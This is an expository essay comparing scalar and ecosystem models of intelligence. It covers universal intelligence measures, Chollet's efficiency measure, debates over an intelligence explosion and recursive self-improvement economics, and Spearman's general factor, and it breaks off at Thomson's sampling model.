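# Intelligence as a single quantity or as a property of an ecosystem of agents

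## The three questions behind the comparison

Many AI researchers use the word "intelligence" to mean the capacity to achieve goals by using information. General intelligence is that capacity across a broad range of goals and surroundings. Researchers work with two rival models of it. On the scalar model, intelligence is one quantity that a system has more or less of, so a chimpanzee, a person and a computer program each have a place on a single line. On the ecosystem model, general intelligence arises from interaction among many specialised parts, people or machines, and is a property of the whole they form. The choice of model affects what a test of an AI system should measure and where to look for powerful or dangerous abilities.

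*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short essay published in March 2026 by three members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, describes intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational, not a single quantity". They doubt that "human scale" picks out any point on a line, because they regard human intelligence as already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They argue against the idea of a "single, titanic mind" that improves itself until all cognition sits in one place, and expect intelligence to grow more as a city does. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) applies the idea to artificial general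 intelligence (AGI), suggesting that it may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

The picture they reject goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the paper, much of this writing assumes a "linear model", in which one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent.

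Few people now defend the linear model in such a bare form. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, treats machine intelligence as a continuum with a theoretical end point, but grants that real systems have jagged abilities, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page by If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning of superintelligent AI, says that intelligence is not a simple scalar but that AI could still far surpass humans.

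People on apparently opposite sides agree about a good deal because the comparison mixes up at least three questions. The first, measurement, is whether one number summarises what a system can do. The second, location, is whether an ability belongs to an individual or to a group together with its tools and institutions. The third, maximisation, is whether there is one thing to increase and whether it can increase indefinitely.

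### Terms

A scalar is a quantity expressed as a single number, so any two systems can be ranked by it. A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each kind of task, which may or may not reduce to a single number.

A specialised agent pursues goals but performs well only in a limited range of tasks. The standard example is a chess program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest one could not find its way to city hall. Several agents, such as the members of a project team, form a collective when their outputs affect one another and an observer can score their combined result. A collective becomes an ecosystem when it has no fixed membership or single designer and its members specialise, compete and depend on one another, as in a city's economy.

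AGI means a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Patchwork AGI is the hypothesis that such ability will first appear in a network of agents, none of them general alone. Its proponents at Google DeepMind acknowledge that convincing evidence of such a system is still missing, according to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), a Russian news article on their proposal.

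### Measurement

Suppose that three systems take three tests, each worth up to 10 points. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Proofs | Translation | Scheduling | Average, equal weights | Average, translation 10%, the others 45% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

A beats B on every test, so A has the higher average under any positive weights, and ranking A above B requires no decision about which tests matter more. C beats A by one point each on proofs and scheduling, but A beats C by four points on translation. If translation carries a share *w* of the total weight, A's average exceeds C's by 4*w* − (1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 1. A is therefore ahead of C when translation counts for more than a fifth of the total and behind when it counts for less, and the scores don't determine how much it should count.

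Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their case against a single number on pairs like A and C. An examiner could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight them, and arrive at an intelligence level of 3.56 by "Model X", but there would always be a "Model Y" that was about as plausible and gave a very different answer. This is a strong argument against precise overall scores, but it doesn't apply to A and B, because A is better at everything. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* illustrates this gap by quoting a parody in which a critic objects that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since height, volume and weight are different things. A lorry is still larger than a person on all three. Good's definition likewise needs no weights, because it describes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in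 "virtually all" domains, which brings back a little of the weighting problem, because someone must decide which defeats do not count.

How often one system beats another on every test depends on how strongly scores on the tests correlate. If the scores were unrelated, and two systems had even chances on each test, one of them would win all *k* tests with probability 2 × (1/2)^*k*, which is one in four for three tests and one in 512 for ten. With strong positive correlations, one system wins every test far more often, and the choice of weights matters less. People's scores on cognitive tests correlate positively, and psychologists summarise much of the shared variation in a single statistical dimension, the general factor. The measurement question is therefore partly empirical, and its answer may differ between populations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against applying the human pattern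 to machines, because a language model's high IQ score does not show the broad competence that the same score might indicate in a person.

### Location

Some writers think the ability has no single owner. Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a thing", and he finds no sign that it will become one entity. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies. To avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, they set the bar for superintelligence above what large, well-coordinated groups of human experts can achieve.

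A usable test of whether a group adds anything comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, who studied a social network populated by AI agents. Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the result of agent *i* working alone on a problem *x*, and let *g* be the result of the whole group of *n* agents under an interaction structure *I*, meaning the pattern of who reads and answers whom. The group shows collective intelligence when

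*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*),

that is, when it does better than its best member alone. The difference between the two sides is the collective gain. If three agents score 60, 70 and 75 alone and 82 together, the gain is 7 points. If they score 72 together, they have beaten their own average of about 68, but the gain is minus 3, and anyone who needed the answer should have asked the best of them and sent the others home.

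Negative gains deserve as much attention as positive ones. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026), a friendly but sceptical reply to Evans and colleagues, points out that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as of collective intelligence, and that nobody yet knows which would prevail among AI agents. Holme also calls it "a big if" whether one can meaningfully compare human, artificial and collective intelligence. The definition depends on such a comparison, since Li and colleagues require a shared scale for the group and its members. They also require the group to manage without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, because they wanted to know whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously. Collective gain in the plain sense does not need that condition, so it also covers designed teams.

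Whether a group outperforms its members can depend on the scale used. Suppose three specialists score (9, 2, 2), (2, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9) on three tests, and an orchestrator, a program that hands each test to the right specialist and collects the results, combines their work. The group scores 9 on every test. Its average of 9 is well above each member's average of about 4.3, because the group is good at a broader range of tests than any one member. On each single test, however, it only matches the specialist who could already score 9.

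Collective gain also depends on "working alone" being a clear condition. For machines it usually is, because one copy can be run with messaging turned off. A person who sits an examination alone still uses a language, a number system and years of schooling that other people made, so on the view of Evans and colleagues the individual score is already partly a collective achievement. Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty in defining "human performance", which changes as textbooks and better tools make people more capable. They therefore have to fix a date for the technology that their imaginary human experts may use.

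The literature often pairs a single scale with the individual and a profile with the ecosystem, but neither pairing is logically necessary. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Anita Woolley and others in which a single statistical factor predicted how human groups performed across varied tasks. If that result holds, a group can have one score. It is also possible to deny that individuals have one, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do for people, animals and AI systems, without attributing intelligence to groups instead.

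### Maximisation

Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that if the vertical axis on a graph of an intelligence explosion has no linear ordering, intelligence cannot be what grows exponentially. An ordering alone is not enough, because a claim about the rate of growth also requires units in which equal steps, or equal ratios, mean the same thing throughout the scale. Suppose that four successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which looks like exponential growth. If the scores show only the order of the systems, we can relabel them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth then looks steady.

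Even a good scale would not guarantee endless growth. The most ambitious scalar measure is universal intelligence, a formal score for an agent's performance averaged over all computable tasks, and it has a maximum. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent can score higher than an ideal one called AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, so real systems can only approach its score. They list other limits, including the speed of light, the time physical experiments take, and problems no algorithm can solve. They still think progress is unlikely to stop near the human level.

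Intelligence can also increase greatly even if no single number measures it. A system that moved from A's profile to (10, 9, 9) would have improved at everything, which would be clear without a formula for combining the scores. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that animal intelligence is not one quantity either, yet humans surpass chimpanzees by a wide margin. Evans and his co-authors strongly oppose the single scale but still expect intelligence to become radically more powerful. A group may also become more capable while its members stay the same. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of the same system would not make any one copy more intelligent, but the copies could staff large organisations that are collectively far more capable.

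An earlier exchange already separated some of these questions. According to Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, the writer Kevin Kelly listed five myths, including the belief that intelligence "can be expanded without limit". In a separate item, he denied that intelligence has a single dimension, in order to challenge the claim that machines are getting smarter exponentially. A reader can accept either point without accepting the other.

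### What "better modelled" can mean

A model of intelligence may predict well, explain well or guide action well, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Prediction is the easiest to check, by testing whether the model forecasts how a system or group will do on tasks it has not yet been given. A single score may predict well without corresponding to anything real. The general factor is the familiar example. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a long dispute between "realists", who take the factor for a unified capacity of the mind, and "pluralists", who take it for a useful summary that may correspond to nothing in nature. Both camps can use the same correlations to make the same forecasts.

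An explanation must also account for what produces the performance. Data alone may not show which account is right. When larger AI models do better on many tasks at once, Oldenburg and colleagues write, a realist sees convergence on one general capacity and a pluralist sees a series of gains on particular benchmarks. To settle the disagreement, the two would have to name a result that one of them expects and the other does not. Oldenburg and colleagues concede in the same paper that pluralism has its own problem. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligence, nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

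How well a model of intelligence guides action depends on who is using it and what they have to decide. A buyer who needs a translator and relies on the last column of the table will choose C, which scored 3 out of 10 at translation. The stakes are larger for governments. Evans and colleagues argue that picturing intelligence as a single mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", and would instead develop norms and institutions for mixed groups of people and machines. A RAND perspective on AI governance makes a similar recommendation because the millions of models and agents already in circulation together have capabilities that no single model has. It also allows that superintelligence may emerge from a single model. A government that takes both possibilities seriously has to watch the leading laboratories and the ecosystem, whichever model of intelligence turns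 out to be more accurate.

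## Intelligence defined as a single quantity

Someone who must choose one AI system before knowing which problems it will face has to decide how much each score in a capability profile matters. Those weights reduce the profile to one number. The best practical argument for a scalar is that everyone who makes such a choice uses one, even if they don't write it down. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the weights are arbitrary, so a defender of the scalar needs weights that don't depend on the examiner's tastes.

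Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their definition on the theory of computation. They began with an informal version, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. They argued that IQ is unsuitable for machines because it scores a person relative to a population, and the population of machines changes every year. They wanted an absolute score that would apply to a fly, a person or a program.

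### Universal intelligence

The formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

The agent *π* is any rule that picks the next action based on the whole history so far. The environment *μ* responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In chess, for example, the observation is the board and the agent is rewarded for winning. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, from noughts and crosses to a stock market.

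*K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce them. The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with each extra bit, so simpler environments get more weight.

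Legg and Hutter justify this preference by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but 10 is the correct answer on IQ tests. If preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent, a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for doing so, even though the simple answer is sometimes wrong.

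Υ is, up to a constant factor, an agent's expected reward in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely to be drawn. Someone choosing a system for unknown problems wants a number of this kind. Υ also ranks some familiar cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learner that records which actions have brought reward, and repeats the best ones nine times out of ten, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Giving it a longer memory or letting it plan two steps ahead generally raises its score again. Legg and Hutter were less sure where to rank people. Because much of the human brain processes input from human sense organs, they thought a person's universal intelligence might not be especially high compared with some learning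 algorithms.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while Agent B does the opposite. The last column of the table reverses the complexities.

| System | Rewards in environments 1, 2 and 3 | Score when *K* = 1, 2, 3 | Score when *K* = 3, 2, 1 |
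|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| A and B together | 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Agent A is more intelligent under the first set of complexities, but B is more intelligent by a factor of six under the second. The ranking changes, even though the agents do not, because the lengths of the programs that describe the environments have changed. These lengths depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run.

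The pair in the bottom row always gives the task to the member who can do it, and scores 0.875 on either machine. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so the pair counts as one agent and is ranked on the same scale as its members. A scalar measure is therefore compatible with the view that intelligence can belong to a collective. The pair's advantage over its best member still depends on the machine, and is 0.375 on the first and 0.125 on the second. The example also assumes that the pair knows which environment it is in, and choosing the right member can be as hard as the task itself.

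### Objections to the weights

The choice of reference machine hardly matters for most purposes, but it can greatly change the weights in this formula. A translator of fixed length lets one machine run any program written for another, so the two values of *K* differ by at most the translator's length. Because *K* is an exponent in the formula, a translator of 100 bits allows the weight of a single environment to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

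Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from the rule brings zero reward for ever. Measured with that machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The construction also works against AIXI, the ideal agent that by definition has the highest score. If AIXI's initial beliefs come from this machine, it follows the bad rule to avoid the punishment, and its score on an ordinary machine can fall almost to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

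Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but dismissing such machines as ones nobody would choose requires a test of naturalness, and the attempts Leike and Hutter review have failed. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the procedure never settles on a stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to a trusted one, but this leaves open who picks the trusted one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that equally plausible models give different answers therefore applies to the formula in a precise form, with reference machines in place of models.

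Leike and Hutter also prove in the same paper that no agent does better than another in every computable environment. At the first point where two agents would act differently, some environment gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the other's, and another environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore beats the other somewhere, and even the pair in the table would lose to A in some environment outside the three. So the simplest kind of ranking, in which one agent is better at everything, makes sense only if the set of environments is restricted first. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the set to tasks of present or future human interest, but note that a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI interesting.

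The preference for simplicity is also open to objection. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Hutter intended this kind of bias, so the objection matters only to someone who doubts that simple environments are the important ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises that doubt. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A hospital or an economy may take a very long program to describe, and an agent's success in environments that short programs can describe is weak evidence that it would do well in either.

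### The no-free-lunch objection

The computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Bruce Edmonds and others concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

Suppose an agent has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess the fourth. If all sixteen strings of four binary digits are equally likely, 0000 and 0001 come up equally often, so a guess of either 0 or 1 is right half the time. The pattern in the first three digits doesn't help, because under equal weighting a string that continues the pattern is no more likely than one that breaks it. Legg and Hutter reply that their formula does not weight environments equally. On any ordinary reference machine, 0000 has a shorter description than 0001, so it gets more weight and a guess of 0 scores higher.

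The reply is correct, and the theorem does not apply to their measure. But if every agent ties under equal weights, any ranking the formula produces comes from its unequal weights. Anyone who treats intelligence as a single quantity therefore has to claim that our world favours some regularities over others, and that the weights reflect them. The first claim is hard to deny, since otherwise nobody could learn anything. The second is harder to defend, because the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter also leave open the possibility that a more general theorem limits how well any computable agent can do, though they knew of none.

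Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The obvious method is to generate random programs, use each as an environment, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Hutter compare the problem to randomness in mathematics, which is exactly defined even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random. The comparison is a fair defence of the definition, but any score for a real system is still an estimate that depends on the method chosen for sampling environments.

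### Measuring efficiency instead

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by the rewards it achieves, regardless of how it achieves them. They would call a gigantic table of precomputed answers intelligent if it did well across all environments. By contrast, François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is what intelligence produces, and that a developer can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old.

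Suppose two programs know equally little about a new card game. One learns to win 80% of its games after 20 practice games, and the other after 20,000. They would then score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. Legg and Hutter's formula would also reflect some of the difference, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns, but the formula does not adjust for what the agent knew at the start.

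Chollet replaces one scalar measure of intelligence with another, though his proposal is sometimes taken as a rejection of the single scale. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes his definition as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required, and notes that it makes general intelligence a matter of degree. He gives up universality, because in his account an intelligence score always refers to a stated scope of tasks. He recommends a human scope, with starting knowledge similar to a person's. Restricting the scope avoids the theorem about rigged environments by excluding those environments, but it also means that two examiners with different scopes may disagree about which system is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of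 intelligence while doubting that the everyday notion reduces to it. A retired surgeon may learn slowly but have forty years of judgement, which a measure of learning alone does not count.

Efficiency also matters when reading claims about today's models. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure together, judged over a whole lifetime of learning. A finished model with fixed parameters is only one product of that procedure. They say their own use of the universal score is "not literal", and their thresholds for AGI and superintelligence refer to human performance instead.

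### The intelligence explosion

Measuring intelligence on a single scale does not determine how fast a system will move along it. The claim about speed comes from Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines, which he thought would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with turning this into a theory of "seed AI", a system whose changes to itself increase its capacity to make further changes. A program that gets better at writing learning programs might meet this condition, but one that gets better at chess by practising does not.

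Yudkowsky also proposed a scalar measure in 2008, which he called optimisation power. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved, and counts how many times one must halve the whole to reach that fraction. With 1,024 possible outcomes, achieving the best scores 10 bits and achieving the 32nd best scores 5. The measure works for any goal because it uses the agent's own ranking. Yudkowsky described intelligence as optimisation power across many domains, relative to the resources used. However, the score depends on what counts as one outcome. Dividing the bad outcomes more finely raises it even though the agent has done nothing more, so this choice affects the result much as the choice of reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's measure.

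In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the possibility of an intelligence explosion with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky held that one project might find the few insights needed for self-improvement and pull ahead of the rest of the world very quickly. He pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain led to enormous changes in ability. Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry had both made growth much faster, but the gains came from many innovations made in different places and spread by trade and copying. He expected AI to develop the same way, with most of its power coming from accumulated knowledge and tools and little from a master design. He therefore expected the economy as a whole to improve itself, without any single machine getting far ahead.

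Hanson's most direct criticism of treating intelligence as a single quantity was a 2011 post called "The Betterness Explosion". It parodies the intelligence explosion argument by imagining a machine that is better at making things better, and so can make itself better without limit. The argument sounds silly because "betterness" is a label for thousands of unrelated improvements, with no common cause to amplify. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was the same sort of label. A good test of any explosion argument is to replace the word with the name of a particular ability and check whether having more of that ability would still help a machine gain more of it. It wouldn't for skill at chess, but it may for skill at AI research.

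Two essays from 2017 added other objections. Kevin Kelly, who denied that intelligence has a single dimension, also argued that thinking alone cannot produce rapid progress, because hypotheses about ageing or physics need experiments, which take time. Chollet, in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", argued that intelligence is always suited to particular circumstances and that most human ability resides in books, tools and institutions. He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces instruments and methods that make more science possible. In his judgement, its progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists and the money spent have grown exponentially.

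### Whether the explosion argument needs a scalar

David Chalmers had already made a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he assumes only that some capacity, G, has two properties. A system with more G can build systems with proportionately more G still, and G roughly tracks other capacities we care about. If we can build a system with more G than we have, G will rise from one generation to the next, and the other capacities will rise with it unless something intervenes. G could be programming skill, for example, because the argument does not require it to measure the mind as a whole.

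The word "proportionate" matters a great deal. If each system has 10% more G than its maker, fifty generations multiply G by about 117. If the first step is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, G never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. There is no explosion in the second case, even though every machine builds a better one. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the things that could defeat his conclusion.

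The first half of the argument therefore still holds if intelligence is not a scalar. The second half, which infers more of every ability from more G, becomes weaker. The correlations behind the general factor make that inference plausible for people, but whether similar correlations hold in machines, and continue to hold far above the human range, is an empirical question. If they don't, a system could write superb training code and remain mediocre at diplomacy. It could still be dangerous, depending on what that code allows its owners to build.

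People's positions show that the two questions are only loosely connected. Chollet proposed a scalar measure of intelligence but rejects the explosion, while Evans and colleagues reject the scalar and write that an intelligence explosion "is already here", in the growing mixture of people and agents who work together. Good's feedback loop also does not have to run inside one machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the loop can pass through a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, a route that Drexler also favours. It adds that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself show that the process sustains itself, since each round has to add to the capacity for the next.

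### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the question in terms that economists can estimate. Their central quantity, *A*, is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Reaching the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019. *A* is useful for the dispute because one can say that it doubled without deciding what intelligence is, whereas ratios of a relabelled intelligence score may have no plain meaning.

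Better algorithms make more capable models, and capable models help researchers to find the next improvement. To describe the strength of each link, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without additional people or computers when

(direct effect of *A* on discovery) + (effect of *A* on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

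The threshold is 1 because a larger stock needs larger additions to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose, using invented values, that 1% more efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% directly, because researchers build on earlier ideas. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth slows unless someone supplies more people or computers. If models become more useful in research and the effect of capability on discovery rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. Good's machine could exist on either side of the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues think he was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable.

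Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion as capability going to infinity in a finite time, which is more than an acceleration. This would happen if, for example, the first doubling took a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, since infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues expect physical limits to bend such a curve into an S shape well before that, but nobody knows where it would bend.

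Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI tools help engineers suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They say this return has been growing, so their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They describe the calculation as rough, and the uncertainty is large. They found no public data, for example, on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research. The gap between 9% and 15% is a reason to doubt that an explosion has started, but a small revision to either number would close much of it.

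### What the loop would improve

The index treats capability as a single number, but Cunningham and colleagues split it into a narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad capability, which does useful work in the rest of the economy. Whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends only on the narrow capability, so AI research could speed up sharply with much less effect on medicine, law and construction. Broad capability also accelerates only if the gains it gets from better algorithms don't shrink too quickly. This condition restates Chalmers's requirement that G track other capacities, in a form that a statistician could in principle measure.

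The same problem can occur within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI improves only the second. If each process initially takes one unit of compute, the total is 2. Making the second process 100 times more efficient reduces the total to 1.01, which is still slightly more than half. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for rapid progress that stalls when the part AI doesn't improve becomes the bottleneck. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

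More researchers would not necessarily remove such bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year, so the number of artificial researchers might grow 18-fold in little more than a year. But researchers also need to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the scarce input, another million artificial researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run them.

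Genewein and colleagues also describe forms of self-improvement other than rewriting code. AI systems can produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. Groups of agents can specialise, which frees resources they can use to specialise further. In both cases, a shared library or a division of labour may improve while every individual agent stays the same, so measuring one model at a time could miss the improvement.

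All these processes need a way to tell an improvement from a change for the worse. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They think self-improvement might stall or degenerate without a score that measures general ability, keeps pace with the systems and remains reliable above the human level. No such score exists. A laboratory can check within hours whether a new program trains a model at lower cost, but it has no comparable test for whether the model has become wiser about public policy. A loop that selects for what it can measure will favour the first kind of gain, and may produce systems that are much better at some tasks than others.

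## How interacting abilities can produce a general factor

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. This is the best evidence that a single score can rank the members of a population. Spearman reported the pattern in *General Intelligence* (1904), based on tests of 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. He measured how finely children from a Berkshire village could tell apart musical notes, shades of grey and weights. At a preparatory school he compared the boys' sense of pitch with their ranks in lessons and in music.

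The table gives the correlations from the preparatory school. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a boy's rank in one subject does not help predict his rank in another.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
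| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink fairly steadily to the right and downwards, which he called a hierarchy. He concluded that all the subjects draw to different degrees on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and most of the later dispute is about whether it is one function or a group.

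### Extracting the factor

Suppose each boy's result in a subject has a part due to a general factor, *g*, and a part specific to that subject. The subject's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two subjects equals the product of their loadings, so the three correlations among three subjects are enough to find their loadings. For classics, mathematics and music, the square of the classics loading is 0.70 × 0.63 / 0.51, or about 0.86. The classics loading is therefore 0.93, which gives loadings of 0.75 for mathematics and 0.68 for music.

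Three loadings will usually fit three correlations exactly, so testing the fit requires a fourth subject. French correlates at 0.83 with classics, which gives it a loading of 0.89. It should then correlate at 0.67 with mathematics and 0.60 with music, and the observed values are 0.67 and 0.57. English fits less well, because the same method predicts a correlation of 0.75 with French, but Spearman found 0.67.

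Modern factor analysis fits all the correlations at once and allows for group factors, because vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. According to Kovacs and Conway, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in a diverse set of tests. They also point out that a table with only positive correlations always yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. This is a theorem, so extracting *g* from such a table adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the correlations.

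### A summary or a cause

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies factor analysis to AI models. It distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical dimension, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Realists and pluralists disagree about psychological *g*.

Statisticians call a variable reflective if it causes the measurements used to estimate it, as a room's temperature causes the readings of the thermometers in it. A formative variable is calculated from its measurements and doesn't cause them. Socio-economic status is formative because researchers calculate it from income, education and occupation. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is also formative, an index of specific abilities.

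The correlations can't settle the matter, because they describe differences between people. They show that someone with a large vocabulary is probably also good at mental rotation, but not that this person uses the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway note that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*, since there would be nobody left to differ from. Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, accepted this distinction. He wrote that one could discover a mental process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing several.

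### Thomson's sampling model

Spearman inferred a general factor from the hierarchy in his table. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the same pattern can arise without one. He began with dice experiments and later proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental elements, which he called bonds.

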